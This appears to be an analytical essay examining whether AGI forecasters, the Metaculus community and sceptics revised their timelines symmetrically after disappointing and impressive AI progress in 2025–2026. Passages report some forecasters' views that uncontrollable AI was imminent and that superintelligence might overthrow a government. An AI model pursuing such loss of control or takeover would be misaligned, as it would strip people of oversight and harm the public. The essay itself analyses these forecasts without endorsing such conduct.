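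But by keeping the same date for two years, he implicitly shortened his timeline by about two years if he gave AGI the same chance every year, or by about six months if he thought the chance started near zero and grew steadily.

His reasoning at the time makes the lower end more likely. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at everything except long tasks that require noticing mistakes and changing plans. Kokotajlo believed that companies had barely begun training for those tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend, if extended, would last beyond 2027. On this reasoning, AGI would come at the end of a programme of work, and GPT-4 and the reasoning models may have been roughly the progress he expected along the way.

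He may also have left the date unchanged when he should have moved it later, and his one-year move in February 2025 may have been partly overdue. The medians alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why they moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his timeline later partly because AI progress disappointed him. His main reason in February 2025 was an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a research engineering benchmark and then added time for each gap between the benchmark and the real job. But Kokotajlo suspected that he found the argument convincing because events such as the pretraining slowdown had already changed his intuitions. In August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he moved his timeline another year and a half later. He announced the change the day after talking with Greenblatt, who had just lengthened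 his own timeline in response to the year's releases. In November, Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Lifland's forecast moved later by four years, mostly because of his own modeling. In July 2025 he cited corrections to his model, along with "downlift", which seems to refer to METR's finding that month that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November he cited early results from the model's replacement, the AI Futures Model, which the group released at the end of December.

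The release post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), contains an unusually frank account of the difference between the two. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The five years broke down roughly as follows:

- Two years came from expecting AI to speed up AI research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had neglected the way research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. It also contained a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up.
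- One year came from expecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.
- One year came from changes to other estimates. Of this, 0.6 years reflected slower progress than predicted in time horizons at an 80% success rate.

Only that last 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, came from disappointment about what AI could do. Even that part left out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% version of the same measure. The group said its modelling improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

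Much of the change in Lifland's forecasts, in both directions, therefore came from a modeling mistake and its correction. Between mid-2024 and April 2025 he moved from 2035 to 2031, largely because early versions of the old model gave sooner dates than he had expected. Between April and November 2025 he moved back to 2035, largely because he corrected that model and then replaced it. He had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, because he assumed that the model had faults he hadn't found.

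He deserves credit for publishing a correction that makes a famous forecast look too early, but it is a weak test of how he responds when AI itself falls short. All four groups of changes also moved the forecast later. If the old model's errors had been random, some of them should have made its dates too late, so the model was probably biased toward early dates from the start. That would be a flaw in the original forecast, which is a different problem from underreacting to bad news.

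Modelling choices can move a forecast more than a year of news does. The group's model assumes that time horizons will probably grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. When Kokotajlo replaced this with ordinary exponential growth and kept his other settings, his model's date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance in the old model and gives it 90% in the new one. He argued to AXRP that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen under ordinary exponential growth. He said that this belief isn't very sensitive to past data. Neither a disappointing benchmark result nor an impressive one would therefore change it much.

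### The influence of colleagues

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later because of work from the same modelling effort that had been moving Lifland's forecast earlier. Kokotajlo had expected AGI sooner than the model's results suggested, and Lifland had expected it later. The gap between their medians shrank from eight years in mid-2024 to three in April 2025.

Other people also influenced Lifland's and Kokotajlo's timelines. In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who choose to work on AI and its safety are disposed to believe in them. By mid-2024 he had spent a lot of time around such people, and he thinks this was at least part of why his forecast moved earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later around the time of his conversation with Greenblatt. The cause of his drop to 2027 in 2022 is less clear. Lifland's notes link it to Kokotajlo's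 joining OpenAI in late 2022, but they also quote Kokotajlo as saying that he joined early that year, when his median was still 2029.

Learning from colleagues is reasonable if they know something you don't, but it means the two men's records are not independent. They share models, data and arguments, so when both move their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, that is closer to one observation than to two. They also chose to write a scenario about AI surpassing humans in 2027, so they can't be treated as representative of forecasters in general.

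### Moving earlier again in 2026

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo was deliberately leaning towards later dates. His intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he thought this was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He then added a year to the model's dates, partly out of caution. He also mentioned private information that pointed towards shorter timelines, and wrote that he expected to shorten his own in his next update, in one to three months.

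That would fit conservation of expected evidence if he had also seen a small chance of a larger move toward a later date, but he didn't mention one. He seems to have had reasons for an earlier forecast that he hadn't yet fully taken into account. If so, he was slow to respond to good news about AI progress, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. He might also have been waiting until he could check the information or discuss it openly.

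He said in advance what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated, though he thought they were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. He would also count it as evidence for shorter timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and for longer ones if it only doubled.

The trends continued. In April the AI Futures Project reported that progress in coding agents had beaten its expectations over the previous three to five months, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time in which time horizons double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The revisions for the Automated Coder were:

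| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The December post had given slightly later starting points, 2030 and mid-2032, so the April revisions may have been a few months larger than the group reported. Both men moved their forecasts earlier even though AI was still progressing more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would still have produced an Automated Coder in 2028, sooner than either man had come to expect.

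One of the April changes rested more on impressions than on measurement. To turn time horizons into a date, a forecaster must decide how long a task an AI has to handle, at 80% reliability, before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo lowered his answer from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, impressed him. Lifland's answer was 125 years. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that this disagreement alone made a fourteen-month difference to the forecast date. Nobody can yet check who is right, so bias could most easily affect the forecast here. But Kokotajlo had used his judgement just as freely in December, when he overruled his intuition and moved his forecast later.

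The August revision was smaller and came more from new methods than from news. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version of the second method, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, or 21 months in total, which gives May 2028.

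Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have given a forecast of late 2027. Kokotajlo used the longer doubling time partly because his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower than the surveys implied. Their influence on this main input favored later dates, although the revision moved his dates earlier overall.

All three methods gave him similar dates, which he saw as a reason to be more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote that its members might have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results before choosing.

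The August post also changed what the group was forecasting. Before then, some members had allowed for government action or other deliberate slowdowns and some had not. From August, all the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes dates earlier for anyone who had allowed for a slowdown, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed. The group didn't estimate the effect, so the new assumption may explain an unknown part of the August change, and of any difference between the November figures and those from before August.

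The direction of Kokotajlo's August revision also depends on the measure. His median for TED-AI moved seven months earlier, but after another four months without TED-AI, his chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028.

### The November revision

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published their largest forecast change since the group began regular updates. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. By the November update, all six authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress.

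Of the two, Lifland must have moved further. In August his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. Twelve weeks later, he thought that even the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. That milestone is harder because it requires the judgement to choose and interpret experiments as well as the ability to do all the coding, so his timeline for coding must have moved at least two years earlier. In 2025 he moved his AGI timeline later twice, by four years in total, but that took seven months.

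For Kokotajlo, odds are a better measure of a revision's size than years, because he had little room left to move in years. His chance of TED-AI before 2028 went from 23% to within the group's range of 35–65%, which multiplied his odds by between 1.8 and 6. His twenty-year move between 2018 and early 2020 had multiplied his odds of human-level AI by 2040 by less than 1.6. The comparison is rough because the fixed years and the definitions differ, but on this measure the November revision was probably the bigger change of mind, although a chart of medians would not show it.

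The authors' shared conclusion was in the middle of the range of dates their methods gave for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the acceleration they had inferred from METR's report, the median was February 2027. Simply extending recent progress in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Extending the productivity gains that employees reported gave mid-2028.

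### Fast moves and slow ones

Kokotajlo moved his timeline later in several steps from February 2025 to January 2026, whereas his November 2026 move to an earlier date took five days. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR published its report on 5 November, after an eleven-week investigation. On its face, this difference in speed is the best support in either man's record for the charge that forecasters move their timelines earlier more readily than later.

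However, the evidence in 2025 came in over many months, from the pretraining slowdown to GPT-5, and no single item was decisive. In November 2026 a lot of evidence came at once, because METR had seen internal data that nobody outside Anthropic could have followed month by month. A forecaster equally willing to revise in either direction would also have revised in several steps in 2025 and in one step in November 2026.

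Both men have also been quick to revise their forecasts later. Kokotajlo added a year and a half to his in August 2025, the month GPT-5 was released, and Lifland added two years to his in July 2025, the month METR published its study of programmers. Their revisions to earlier dates were not always fast. The April 2026 update came two months after the February coding models because the group was working to a roughly quarterly schedule, and Lifland took about two and a half years to move his forecast from 2060 to 2038.

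Publication dates are an imperfect record of when someone changed their mind. The November authors believed that companies were about to build AI they could not control, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in development. They said they were publishing quickly because the matter was urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors. Forecasters who conclude that AGI will probably take longer have no similar reason to publish quickly.

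A more telling difference is that the group understood its error better before moving its forecasts later than before moving them earlier. By the end of December 2025, its members had rebuilt their model and could explain, year by year, why the old one's forecasts had been too early. In November 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier without a firm conclusion about why the new model's had been too late. The group seems to have applied a lower standard of proof to short timelines. This applies less to Kokotajlo, who had pushed his forecast back by two and a half years by August 2025, without waiting for the new model.

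## Did other named forecasters move both ways?

Kokotajlo and Lifland share models and data, so their records aren't enough to show how other forecasters behave. FutureSearch's 2026 chart, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, tracks repeated forecasts by thirteen people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools.

The author included only forecasters who had published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. Their definitions of AGI also had to be close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The author rounded the date each forecast was made to one of four points: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025, and April 2026.

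Most of the forecasters moved their timelines earlier in 2023 and 2024, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was an exception. In 2025, several forecasters, including Peter Wildeford, moved their timelines later, and only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Every revision in early 2026 was to an earlier date. Forecasters who ignored disappointments would not have moved their timelines later in 2025.

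The chart is too coarse to support much more than that. Its author matched the definitions by hand and admits to being generous, for example by treating a "superhuman coder" as roughly equivalent to an AI that can do 99% of remote work. Many of the confidence intervals are guesses. Rounding also hides some revisions. In April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier by one year, but the chart doesn't show this because April counts as early 2025. As a result, Todd appears to be the only person who moved earlier that year.

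The choice of forecasters is a bigger problem. Someone who dismisses a disappointment has no new forecast to publish, and the chart leaves out anyone who made one forecast and never revised it. The charge of asymmetric updating is largely about such people. The finding for early 2026 also covers only forecasters who revised, so it doesn't show how many saw the same evidence and kept their dates.

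Todd was probably an exception because he had expected slower progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd explained in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the new trend and the old one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025. These were forecasts of benchmark scores, so they don't prove why his AGI date moved, but progress that disappointed forecasters with high expectations could easily have exceeded his.

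### Greenblatt's retreat and return

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, published the clearest recorded response to a disappointment. At the start of 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In a post for Redwood Research on 20 August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

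He had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly increasing the amount of trial-and-error training they gave their models, and he thought they might also get much larger training runs to work well. If both had gone well, AI might have nearly maxed out SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software bugs), scored 75–80% on Cybench (a set of hacking challenges), and handled eight-hour tasks by August. But there were no very large jumps, and he thought even the modest speed-up in time horizons might have been a one-off gain from o3.

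Greenblatt then worked out what fully automating AI research by 2029 would require. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, around August 2029, which was already too late. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require an average doubling time of 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought going from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering would take about two more years, and automating all of AI research might take another three to eighteen months. His central guesses add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which is consistent with a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

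Greenblatt also considered a reason to raise his 2033 probability. AI progress might have levelled off soon after GPT-4, but it had continued at or above its earlier trend, which made it safer to extrapolate that trend for several more years. He thought this argument was reasonable but outweighed by the absence of unusually fast progress. This may be why his probability for 2033 fell much less than his probability for 2029. The year had ruled out some of the fastest routes to automated research while making steady progress look more likely to continue.

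Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% was about the right size for someone following conservation of expected evidence, and staying at 25% would have been the mistake that Omar avoided. Greenblatt called very fast progress in 2025 "pretty plausible" without giving a probability, but suppose he had given it 30%. Since a year without it took him down to 15%, a year with it should have taken him up to about 48%, because 0.3 × 48% plus 0.7 × 15% is about 25%. A rise to 48% seems a sensible response to AI handling eight-hour tasks by August.

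A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and still be developing stronger models. But most of Greenblatt's argument was about the trend over the whole year, so it didn't depend much on why GPT-5 was unimpressive.

Early in 2026 he revised his forecast again, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to "a bit below 30%", and in a footnote he gave the figure as perhaps 26%. This can be compared directly with his August revision, which was for the start of 2029, effectively the same date.

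| Revision | Date in question | Probability of full automation | Effect on the odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Start of 2029 | 25% to 15% | Nearly halved | −0.64 |
| August 2025 | Start of 2033 | 50% to 45% | Cut by almost a fifth | −0.20 |
| Early 2026 | End of 2028 | 15% to 26% | Doubled | +0.69 |

The move back was almost exactly as large as the move away. The 0.05 difference is negligible, since changing the 15% by one point would shift either figure by more than that.

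He didn't update much on the first piece of good news, either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he reasoned that some models are bound to be unusually large improvements. He became more convinced when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

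These projects needed no new ideas, and an AI could easily check their results. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on such work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about twenty times as long. He also reported evidence against short timelines. AI's judgement was still poor and was improving more slowly than its other skills, and it did a lot of stupid things when he tried to use it to automate research projects. In the week before he published, he moved his forecast moderately later after thinking it over.

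His median dates moved less evenly. Greenblatt has said that, from the start of 2025, his median for full automation moved about two years later, from roughly January 2032 to January 2034. By spring 2026 he had a median of early 2031 for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. That is about three years earlier than January 2034, but some of the difference is because parity is an easier milestone. His starting point is also uncertain, because his August post implies a median of around January 2033 at the start of 2025, a year later than the date he gave elsewhere, and he acknowledges partly reconstructing the earlier figures.

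Greenblatt also pointed out an asymmetry in his own forecast. He expects time horizons eventually to grow faster than exponentially, and in 2026 this seemed to be happening on easily checked software tasks, somewhat sooner than his median guess. In a footnote he wrote that he would have moved his forecast earlier even if this growth had started exactly on schedule. His timeline is long mainly because many things could each go slowly, so learning that one of them is on schedule rules out some of the latest dates. This is a legitimate reason to move earlier without being surprised, as long as he also moves later when the expected acceleration doesn't appear.

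He then described evidence that would make him move much further. Anthropic had reported in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made its staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt doubted this and guessed that the figure was closer to 1.55 times. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if he became convinced of the fourfold figure, his median for the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for parity from five years away to about 2.5. He estimated that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

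METR's November estimate was close to that, since its figures imply that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. If Greenblatt had then cut his estimate of the time remaining by more than half, the change would have followed from what he wrote seven months earlier, and critics couldn't fairly have called it a lurch. He didn't say how much later he would move his forecast if the productivity gain turned out to be smaller than his guess, so his post only tests revisions toward earlier dates.

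### Why opinion swung in 2025

Few people documented their reasoning as well as Greenblatt. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why so many others had also moved their timelines later. Like many people, he had been very excited by the first reasoning models. A senior employee of an AI company told him that they had lengthened their own timeline because the models' skill at mathematics and code had not carried over to messier work. The employee had considered this kind of transfer a plausible route to very rapid progress, and it now seemed to be ruled out.

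Limited computing power was another reason. According to the 80,000 Hours episode, companies had increased models' thinking time from almost none to about a minute, but the world didn't have enough computer chips to repeat an increase of that size. Trial-and-error training also seemed very inefficient, because a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

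Some older doubts became more prominent too. AI models didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. Most of the work at an AI company isn't software engineering, so even free and instant programming might speed up research only modestly. Wiblin wasn't sure all this justified the change in mood, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up when the previous method stopped producing gains.

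The argument about cost turned out to be weak. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says that by July 2026 a Redwood Research analysis had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. Ord's estimate also rested on thin data from early reasoning models. Wiblin had moved his timelines later partly because of an argument he then had to withdraw. This counts somewhat against the view that people in AI accept bad news only when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

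In February, Wiblin had added a note to the January episode because opinion had reversed almost as soon as he finished recording it. He thought the swing from urgency in early 2025 to calm in October had probably gone too far, and that the swing back was probably going too far as well. If so, people were overreacting in both directions, which is different from updating more readily in one direction than the other. However, he was describing a community's mood and gave no measurements.

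In January he himself would have been shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, and thought it started to become plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these dates about a year earlier.

He explained that evidence should count only to the extent that it surprised him. Five developments had beaten his expectations, including very rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and useful AI agents arriving about a year early. AI's continued failure at messy real-world work, such as running a shop, counted toward a later forecast. He gave no weight to two impressive results. He had expected time horizons to double every four months, and he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics when OpenAI disproved a famous conjecture in May.

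Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, changed his mind much faster. According to Wiblin, he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool handed to his profession. He didn't publish a new date, so we can't tell how far his timeline moved.

### What the sceptics did

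People who expect AGI late could be biased the other way, and treat every breakthrough as irrelevant.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of the most influential sceptics in 2025. He argued that AI was becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Early in 2026, despite the improvement in coding agents, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He announced the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), and attributed it to three months of debate and of watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. He also cited METR's report as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

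In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn as people do held back its usefulness. If the coding agents of late 2025 should have changed his mind, he took most of a year to react to good news. But those agents were mainly evidence about programming, and his doubts were about learning on the job, so waiting may have been reasonable. His change of mind was also not fully independent of other forecasters' views, because Thomas Larsen, who is also in FutureSearch's chart, helped him research and write the essay.

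Ege Erdil has had some of the longest timelines of any forecaster who publishes dates. In 2025 he and Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode titled "AGI is still 30 years away". In November 2026, when Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, he debated Kokotajlo on the same podcast. His median for full automation was then 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If the earlier title reflected his own median, his estimate of the time remaining had fallen by more than half. The comparison is rough because the title rounds off two people's views and may refer to a different milestone.

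Erdil had good reason to move his AGI timeline earlier. In 2023 he described a median scenario in which individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year ten years later. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed that figure within three years and was $47 billion by May 2026.

Erdil still reacted less to the events of 2026 than Kokotajlo did. He gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI would improve itself so quickly that years of progress would take only months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better without more computing power or new real-world data. METR had measured faster progress at one company but not how long such a feedback loop could continue, so Erdil could accept its whole report and still revise his forecast less than Kokotajlo did.

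Better-known sceptics have moved their timelines earlier too. Wiblin cited an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how short "long" timelines had become. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if possible at all, but by early 2026 they thought it was probably about ten years away. They did respond to the breakthroughs, though perhaps too slowly.

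In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote that the world was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021. He seems to have meant that AI had advanced faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he had considered. Mowshowitz reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that by November Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year, assuming no slowdown. The two statements use different measures, and neither shows how he reacted to the disappointments of 2025.

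At least one person moved back towards later dates in November, while most were moving earlier. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about AI, had published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. By 22 November he was less comfortable with that position, and he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were updating too quickly. Like Erdil, he pointed out that AI speeding up AI research is little evidence that it will soon master every other field. He also suspected that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli didn't give a probability, but he partly reversed his update within three weeks of the report that prompted it, without any new disappointment in AI's performance.

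## What do forecasting platforms and surveys show?

Most of the named forecasters are people who had a change of mind to announce. Platforms and surveys collect answers from hundreds or thousands of people, including many who have never explained their views in public. For example, Metaculus users have been answering the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) since August 2020.

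Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and a second Longterm Wiki page set out four conditions, all of which a single AI system must meet:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can send it text, images and audio and ask hard questions designed to expose it as a machine.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions.
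- It averages at least 90% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The robotics condition makes forecasts on this question less sensitive to news about language models. Someone who thinks it will be the last condition to be met can reasonably keep the same date after an impressive or disappointing chatbot.

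### The Metaculus median since 2020

In 2020 the Metaculus median was about 50 years away, and most of the fall since then happened in a single year. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in spring 2023 that the median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about twelve months. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median as 2040 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can account for only part of the fall. The remaining time had already halved by that October, from 35 years to about 18, and it halved again by the following spring.

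| Date of forecast | Median date | Years remaining | People who had forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 | | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 18 | | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
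| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | About 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 | About 1,900 | Metaculus |

The last row comes from before METR's November report, so it leaves out whatever Metaculus users made of that.

### How much of 2025 was the calendar?

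In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In December 2024, those years were 2027 and 2031. The loss of confidence is smaller than the two-year shift suggests, because about fourteen months passed between the forecasts. The time remaining until the 50% date grew only from about 6.5 years to 7.4, if each year is taken at its midpoint. The exact dates in the table give an even smaller increase, from 7.0 years to 7.1.

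In December 2024 users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by late July 2027. If they gave it a 5% to 11% chance of arriving in the next fourteen months, the passage of that time without AGI would alone have moved their median to between autumn 2032 and mid-2034. Their actual median in February 2026 was April 2033, so over the whole period they behaved roughly as if the good and bad news had cancelled out.

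In between, though, they had moved a long way in both directions. The median date moved earlier by 21 months between December 2024 and February 2025, around the time OpenAI presented o3, and later by 27 months between February and August. The two moves are easier to compare as probabilities for a fixed date. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles puts users' probability of AGI by early April 2030 at about 40% in December, 50% in February and 38% in August. The probability therefore rose ten points and then fell twelve, and the passing of six months explains perhaps two to four points of the fall. So the response to disappointing news in 2025 was about as large as the response to the good news just before it.

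These two moves are some of the best evidence against the charge, because they came close together and on the same question. The evidence would be stronger if we knew what had disappointed users. It can't mainly have been GPT-5, which OpenAI released only two days before the August copy of the page. Over the next six months, the predicted time left until AGI hardly changed.

A chart of median dates is even more misleading for 2026, because the median moved later even though users had, on balance, treated the news since February 2025 as a reason to expect AGI sooner. The October 2026 median was November 2030, seven months later than the February 2025 median. But in February 2025, users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026, and by late October it had not arrived. With no other news, their new median should have been the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which was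 in 2033 or 2034. The actual median was about three years earlier than that.

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

Users' estimates of the time remaining until AGI fell from 35 years to 8.5 during 2022 and 2023, and have never risen by nearly as much. The largest increase in the table is from 5.1 years to 7.1, between February 2025 and February 2026. This difference would settle the question if it were about the size of revisions.

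But the surprise in 2022 and early 2023 was larger than the one in 2025. In the earlier period, people who had expected to wait decades for AGI saw language models do work they had thought was far off. In 2025, AI progress fell short of high hopes, but Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were still growing faster than their long-run trend. An even-handed crowd would have needed much worse news to quadruple its estimate of the time left until AGI, perhaps a collapse in funding or several years without better models. Nothing like that has happened since the question opened, so we can't tell how users would have responded.

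The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 may also have put AGI too late, in which case the fall was a correction, and perhaps an overdue one, as Yudkowsky argued at the time.

### Moving without changing anyone's mind

All of this treats Metaculus users as one person, but the site's headline figure, the community prediction, can change without any of them changing their mind. It is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and each forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. In an example from Metaculus with three imaginary users, Alex gives an event an 80% chance throughout, Bailey gives it 60% for three days and then withdraws, and Cedar joins on the second day and gives it 20%. The community prediction starts at 70%, drops to 60% when Cedar joins and to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

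Newcomers could easily have contributed to the drop in Metaculus's median AGI date in 2022 and 2023. The Decoder reports that the number of people answering the site's question about "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 by spring 2023. If a famous new model attracts people who are already excited about AI, they will pull the median earlier, and a dull few months won't attract a matching group of sceptics. The community prediction would then move earlier more readily than later, even if each forecaster revised equally readily in both directions.

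The number of forecasters on the main question doesn't fit this story well after 2024. The question gained 62 forecasters (about 30 a month) between December 2024 and February 2025, as the median moved earlier, and 242 (about 40 a month) over the next six months, as the median moved later. Between August 2025 and October 2026, when the median moved earlier overall, the rate fell to about eleven a month. A rush of new enthusiasts therefore seems unlikely to explain the shift in 2026, although these totals include everyone who has ever answered and don't show who was active or what the newcomers predicted.

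The loss of forecasters who stop participating may matter more. Metaculus scores its users when a question resolves, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little to gain by repeating that forecast every few months. If people like that stop forecasting, recent forecasts will come mainly from those who think AGI is close. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer are unusually interested in AI. Enthusiasts could also lose interest after a disappointment, which would shift forecasts later for a while, but they seem more likely to stay.

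Out-of-date forecasts slow the community prediction's response to both breakthroughs and disappointments, and they also make it earlier than it would be if all members updated their forecasts today. If a user entered 2031 in 2023 and never returned, the platform still counts the forecast as 2031, although the passing of time alone should have moved that date later. The bias grows with the number of such forecasts. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces it but does not remove it.

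The weakly general question may be an example of this problem. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed its lower quartile as 23 September 2026. Taken literally, this means users thought there was a 25% chance that a qualifying system had been announced more than a month earlier, although the question was still open. Some users may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually agree. Others probably haven't looked at their forecasts for some time.

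Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires one system that can, among other things, do the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from images and explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast was January 2026 in spring 2023, December 2026 in a copy of the page saved in December 2024, May 2027 in a copy from July 2025, and June 2028 in a copy from June 2026. In each of the three copies, the median was about two years after the date of the copy.

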